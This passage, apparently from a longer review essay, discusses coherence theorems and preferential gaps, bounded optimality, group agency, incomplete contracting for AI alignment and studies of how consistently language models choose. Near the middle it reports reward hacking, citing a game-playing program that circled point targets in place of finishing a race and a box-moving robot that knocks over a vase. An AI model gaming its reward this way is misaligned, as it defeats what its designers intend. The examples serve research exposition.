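Completeness is harder to defend in this way. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, examined the "coherence theorems" that AI safety writers had cited for more than a decade and found that none of them proves what the writers claimed. The claim was that an agent is liable to choose a strategy worse than another available one unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not concern losses, and the complete class theorem, which does concern inferior strategies, assumes complete and transitive preferences.

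Thornley distinguishes two ways of having no preference between options. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will choose whichever one gains an extra dollar. But someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still have none if the egg comes with an extra dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with one violates completeness. Simon's job seeker, who has no common unit for salary and climate, may have many such gaps.

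Suppose an agent with this gap holds the egg and a dollar. It swaps them for the album, since it does not prefer what it has. Then it swaps the album for the egg alone, for the same reason, and has lost a dollar.

But its preferences don't require the second swap. Thornley's agent follows a policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. It has turned down the egg with a dollar, so it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. Thornley argues that if an agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee its choices, this policy protects it from every money pump against completeness and never makes it act against a preference.

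An agent with circular preferences can't follow the policy as easily. After giving up A for C in the first pump, it would have to refuse to trade C for B because it likes B less than A, even though it prefers B to C.

An agent with gaps in its preferences cannot be represented as maximising expected utility. If such an agent can still avoid losses, then avoiding losses does not show that an agent is a maximiser. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they do not apply to such an agent as they stand.

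### Whether capable agents will be maximisers

Some critics thought Thornley was arguing over a word, since the theorems clearly concern coherence, whatever people call them. They thought completeness was a reasonable assumption and asked him for a concrete example of a highly capable, economically useful system that lacks it and does not look foolish. The forum discussion *there are no coherence theorems* includes an exercise in which doubters take any choices that supposedly cannot fit expected utility and work out how to pump money from the agent or offer it money that it would pass up.

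Another objection is that Thornley's policy makes an agent's preferences look complete. Once the agent has given up the egg and a dollar for the album, it behaves as though the album were at least as good. As it meets more options, its past choices fill more of the gaps in its preferences, and an observer may be able to describe its later behaviour with a single ranking. But that ranking depends on the order of the offers. Someone who wants to predict the agent's behaviour cannot simply look for its utility function, because which function fits depends partly on the agent's history.

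A stronger objection to incomplete preferences is that they can lead an agent to pass up money. In 2019 John Wentworth described an agent with such preferences as a committee of maximisers, each with a veto. Suppose the first member would gain 3 and the second would lose 1 under one scheme, and the reverse under another. The committee rejects each scheme, although adopting both would leave each member 2 better off. In 2023 Wentworth and David Lorell argued that the members would therefore gain by committing to deals that make the committee's preferences complete. This gives capable agents a reason to complete their preferences even if nobody can pump money from them. The argument works only if the members can make such deals and keep to them, which is the condition Coase examined for neighbours.

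Bales also doubts that advanced AI systems will satisfy the axioms, but mainly because the benefits of consistency may not justify the computation it takes. A money pump does no harm unless someone knows the agent's preferences, has the right goods to offer and wants to exploit the agent. Such a person might have easier methods. For example, an investor who understands the stock market better can take money from an agent whose preferences are perfectly consistent. Checking preferences for consistency over a detailed picture of the world also takes a great deal of computation that the system could use for something else. Bales points out that company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences, and that competition has not made them stop voting this way.

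He also argues that nobody has found a true money pump for continuity. An agent that violates it may pay a penny to avoid any risk, however small, of some terrible outcome, which may be unwise but does not guarantee a loss.

Bales still allows that pressure to avoid exploitation may push AI systems closer to maximising, especially in situations they often face. This weaker prediction seems right, although selection among AI systems would have to meet the conditions that Winter set out for firms. Thornley's argument does not rule out such pressure, and his critics have not shown that this pressure would produce a complete ranking.

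### The best program for the machine

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) built Simon's point about computation into a definition of rationality, forty years after he made it. The paper describes an agent by a function f that takes everything the agent has perceived so far and returns an action. A perfectly rational agent has the f with the highest expected value in its environment. No real computer can carry out that function in chess, because a program that completed the search for the best move might take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

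They therefore compare programs instead of acts. Let M be a machine, ℒ the set of programs it can run, and V(l, M, E) the expected value of running program l on that machine in a range of environments E. A program is bounded-optimal if it is

argmax V(l, M, E), over all l in ℒ.

The optimal program does at least as well on average as any other program the machine could run. A personal computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of chess programs, so at least one has the best expected score against a given group of opponents under tournament rules. Unlike perfect rationality, this is a standard that some program can always meet.

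One of their examples is a machine that reads addresses and must sort each letter before the next one arrives. Suppose it has a quick method that takes 2 seconds and gives an answer worth 0.4 on average, and a slow method that takes 5 seconds and gives an answer worth 0.8. When time runs out, it uses the best answer it has, and having no answer is worth 0.

| Time available | Quick only | Slow only | Quick, then slow |
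|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 6 seconds | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Anything from 0 to 10 seconds, equally likely | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.44 |

If the time available is known, running one method is enough, as Russell and Subramanian prove in general. If it is uncertain, the best program here gets a rough answer first and then tries to improve it. The designer has already settled how long the machine should compute, so the machine never has to calculate that itself.

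Bounded optimality frees the machine from the regress but not the designer, who must find the best program and know how likely each environment is. The house seller in Simon's example lacked that knowledge. Russell and Subramanian expected strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve for all but simple agents.

They also proposed a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. On sufficiently hard problems, the program must do as well as the best program, but it may use a machine that is faster by some fixed factor. In the simplest case, a designer can meet this standard without knowing the deadline, by running in turn the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and so on. If time runs out after 7 seconds, the 8-second program needs to have finished by then. The first four programs together take at most 15 seconds on the original machine, and a machine four times as fast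 can do 28 seconds' worth of work in 7.

When an answer loses value with delay but the program gets no signal of a deadline, it also needs a rule for stopping. Russell and Subramanian give it an aspiration level, so that it stops once an answer is good enough. This makes Simon's satisficing part of an optimal design. Russell and Subramanian had criticised Simon's work for describing how real decision-makers behave without offering a general method for designing better ones. Their own theory provides one, but only for a designer who can specify the environments and say how good each result would be, so it does not replace Simon's account of what people do when they cannot specify these things.

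### Firms, committees and divided minds

A theorist can treat a group as one agent if a single member makes every decision or if all the members rank the options alike. Otherwise the group needs a way to combine the members' rankings. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities if the members and the group all satisfy the four axioms and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is.

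Harsanyi's theorem describes what a unified group would look like, but many real decision procedures do not produce such a group. Majority voting can produce cyclic preferences, whether in a committee or in Coase's vote among desires. The theorem also assumes that the members agree on the probabilities. If they don't, they may all favour the same venture for contradictory reasons, and a group that always follows their unanimous preferences may be unable to maximise expected utility.

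Fairness is another difficulty. Suppose a committee must send Ann or Ben on an unpleasant trip, and would rather toss a coin than name either of them. No expected utility function over "Ann goes" and "Ben goes" fits this preference, because the coin toss's expected utility is an average of the two outcomes' utilities and cannot be higher than both. Making the method of selection part of the outcome restores consistency, but as with Sen's last apple, the modeller has to know what the committee cares about to find the right description.

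Coase's example of the rancher and the farmer suggests a different test of whether two people can be modelled as one agent. When bargaining is free, they choose the same herd size as a single owner of both properties would, so modelling them as one maximiser of joint profit predicts that size correctly. If the cost of reaching an agreement rises above what they would gain from it, the same model can predict the wrong size, even though their preferences haven't changed.

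On this view, the boundary of a composite agent, like that of a firm, depends on the cost of coordinating its parts, so it may differ between decisions. An airline might act as one agent when it orders aircraft, because a few executives can compare all the options, but as several agents when it sets thousands of fares a day. A group may also leave an inconsistency in place because removing it would cost more than the benefit.

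Like Coase's theory of the firm, the idea explains little unless someone measures the costs of coordination. It is even harder to apply to a single mind, because there are no contracts between desires. The psychiatrist George Ainslie has treated personal rules, such as never drinking alone, as bargains between a person's present and future selves. This is only a metaphor unless psychologists can say what makes such a bargain costly and predict when it will fail.

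### Incomplete contracts with machines

David Parkes and Michael Wellman argued in *Science* in 2015 that AI researchers are trying to build the perfectly rational agent of economic theory, which they called *machina economicus*. They suggested that economic theory might fit such machines better than it fits people, and that markets for machines could therefore use rules that demand more rationality than people have. The phrase "consumers without humanity", which Coase meant as a complaint, would then accurately describe the traders. But Simon's objection would still apply, since machines also have limited time and computing power.

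A machine that maximises well can still maximise the wrong thing. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the reward function a designer gives a machine with the terms of a contract. An ideal contract would specify the reward for every action in every circumstance. People can't write one because they cannot foresee everything, drafting is expensive, and courts cannot verify some facts. Designers face similar limits. OpenAI once rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, and the program learned to circle round the targets that gave points instead of finishing the race.

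Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also discuss a robot rewarded only for moving boxes across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, it will knock the vase over. A human mover with an equally brief contract would walk round it, because law, custom and her own conscience supply terms that the contract leaves out. Coase had explained employment by the advantages of leaving a contract's details open, but he could assume that the worker would understand what the employer left unsaid. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that machines, too, will need to draw on outside norms, but they do not show how to build a machine that can.

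Economists offer more definite advice about what to reward. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong incentives for work that is easy to measure can draw effort away from work that is harder to measure. A fixed salary may be better for a teacher than pay based on test scores, which would encourage her to neglect teaching creative problem-solving. For the same reason, a designer who cannot reliably reward a self-driving car for courtesy may do better to weaken its reward for speed.

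The comparison with contracts assumes that the machine pursues the reward function its designer wrote. Developers also use rewards to train language models, but researchers have to test separately whether a trained model chooses as though it were maximising the same reward, or any stable function.

### Measuring goal-directedness

In 2024 Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It compares two ways of predicting a system's choices. One assumes the system pursues a given goal, with some allowance for mistakes, and the other assumes it chooses at random. The more the first improves on the second, the more goal-directed the system is.

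Suppose a mouse can turn left or right, and cheese is equally likely to be on either side. If the mouse always finds the cheese, assuming that it wants cheese reduces the information an observer needs to predict each turn by one bit, the amount in the result of a coin toss. The reduction is about 0.19 bits if the mouse finds the cheese three times in four, and zero if it finds the cheese half the time.

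A mouse that always turns left also scores zero for wanting cheese, but it scores a full bit if the researcher allows goals such as "turn left". The measure quantifies how well a goal predicts behaviour, but the researcher still has to choose which goals to consider, as with any other restriction on a utility function.

In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues took another approach, testing language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks that required gathering information, thinking and carrying out a plan. By testing the parts of each task separately, they estimated how well a model could do if it used all its relevant abilities. Most of the models fell short of that, and encouragement made only a moderate difference. The researchers set the goals themselves, so they did not have to guess them, but a model that falls short may be unable to combine steps that it can do separately.

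### How consistently language models choose

Yiting Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a version of Afriat's test in 2023. *Revealed Rationality* reports that its average score was above 0.997 in choices about risk, time, sharing and food, which was higher than people's scores in comparable experiments. But each choice involved only two goods, and the number of budgets was fairly small. Wen found in 2025 that telling a model to answer as an economist or a biotechnology expert made it substantially less consistent.

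*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) questions how well such tests fit language models. The theory assumes a single agent choosing from explicit budgets, but the tests treat the prompt as something like a budget and the generated text as the chosen bundle. Wen's result makes the problem worse, because if giving the model a new role changes its choices, the preferences may belong to the model and its instructions together.

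Other researchers ask language models to compare pairs of outcomes. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reported that larger models gave fewer circular answers than smaller ones and that a utility function predicted their choices more accurately.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested twelve models in June 2026, including GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and several from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The models chose between investments by giving a single letter, without reasoning first. A language model turns internal scores into probabilities for its next word or symbol, and they prove that this rule is mathematically the same as a standard economic model in which each option has a utility plus random noise. This equivalence holds whatever the scores are, so we can learn no more about a model's goals from the proof alone than we can about the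 toy car's goals from its utility function.

They therefore restricted the function. If an investment has an average return of μ per cent and a standard deviation of σ (a measure of how much the return varies), its value is

μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where a higher β means a stronger dislike of risk. They estimated β at 0.0031 for Qwen 3 (8B) and 0.0114 for Ministral 3 (8B). Suppose one investment returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 35%. The formula gives them values of 4.6 and 7.8 for Qwen, and 3.6 and −3.6 for Ministral, so it predicts that Qwen will usually take the riskier one and Ministral the safer one.

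On a scale where 1 is perfect, the twelve models scored between 0.857 and 1 for transitivity, with Claude 4.5 Haiku the lowest. They did much worse when the researchers added a third investment that was clearly inferior. This should not have changed the odds between the original two, but scores ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 (8B) down to 0.122 for Gemma 4 (31B). (Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. It is different from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which concerns mixing lotteries.)

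Buchanan and Foster averaged each model's answers over both orders of the options before they checked transitivity. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, give a reason for caution about such averaging. They asked GPT-5.2 and versions of Llama, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, again without reasoning, which of two wrongs was worse. The wrongs came from seven categories, such as disloyalty and physical harm. Each model faced twelve sets of comparisons, covering six levels of severity and both orders of presentation.

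The model's more probable answers fitted a single ranking in 36 of the 60 sets, but it gave at least 90% probability to every answer the ranking required in only 8. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the pattern of inconsistencies, in 26 of 30 cases. Yet when Wasson and colleagues averaged everything, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking, and the four rankings were almost identical.

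The models' answers were still far from random. Ranking seven categories takes 21 comparisons, and if each were a coin flip, the results would fit a single ranking only about once in 416 attempts. So 36 out of 60 is evidence of a good deal of structure, but not of a moral ranking that stays the same when the options are reordered. Averaging may be less misleading for Buchanan and Foster's investments, which differ only in two numbers. Wasson and colleagues also note that models allowed to reason before answering have reached different conclusions in other studies, so neither set of scores necessarily applies to such models.

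An agent can rank outcomes very consistently without being motivated by that ranking. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven language models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, to choose between outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. They fitted a utility function to each model's choices, and it correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won.

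If the rankings worked as motives, the models should have written better when the prize was an outcome they ranked highly. Judges who did not know the prize preferred that work 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the researchers urged the models to try hard, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time, so the models were able to write better. The models also wrote worse when the prize was a harmful cause, so the prize could affect their writing.

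One would expect this result if the utility function only summarises answers to one kind of question. A maximiser that did not believe in the sponsor could also write equally well for both prizes, but the response to harmful causes makes that explanation less likely, unless safety training produces such a response whatever the model believes. Zhou and Ackerman cite another 2026 study, by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.
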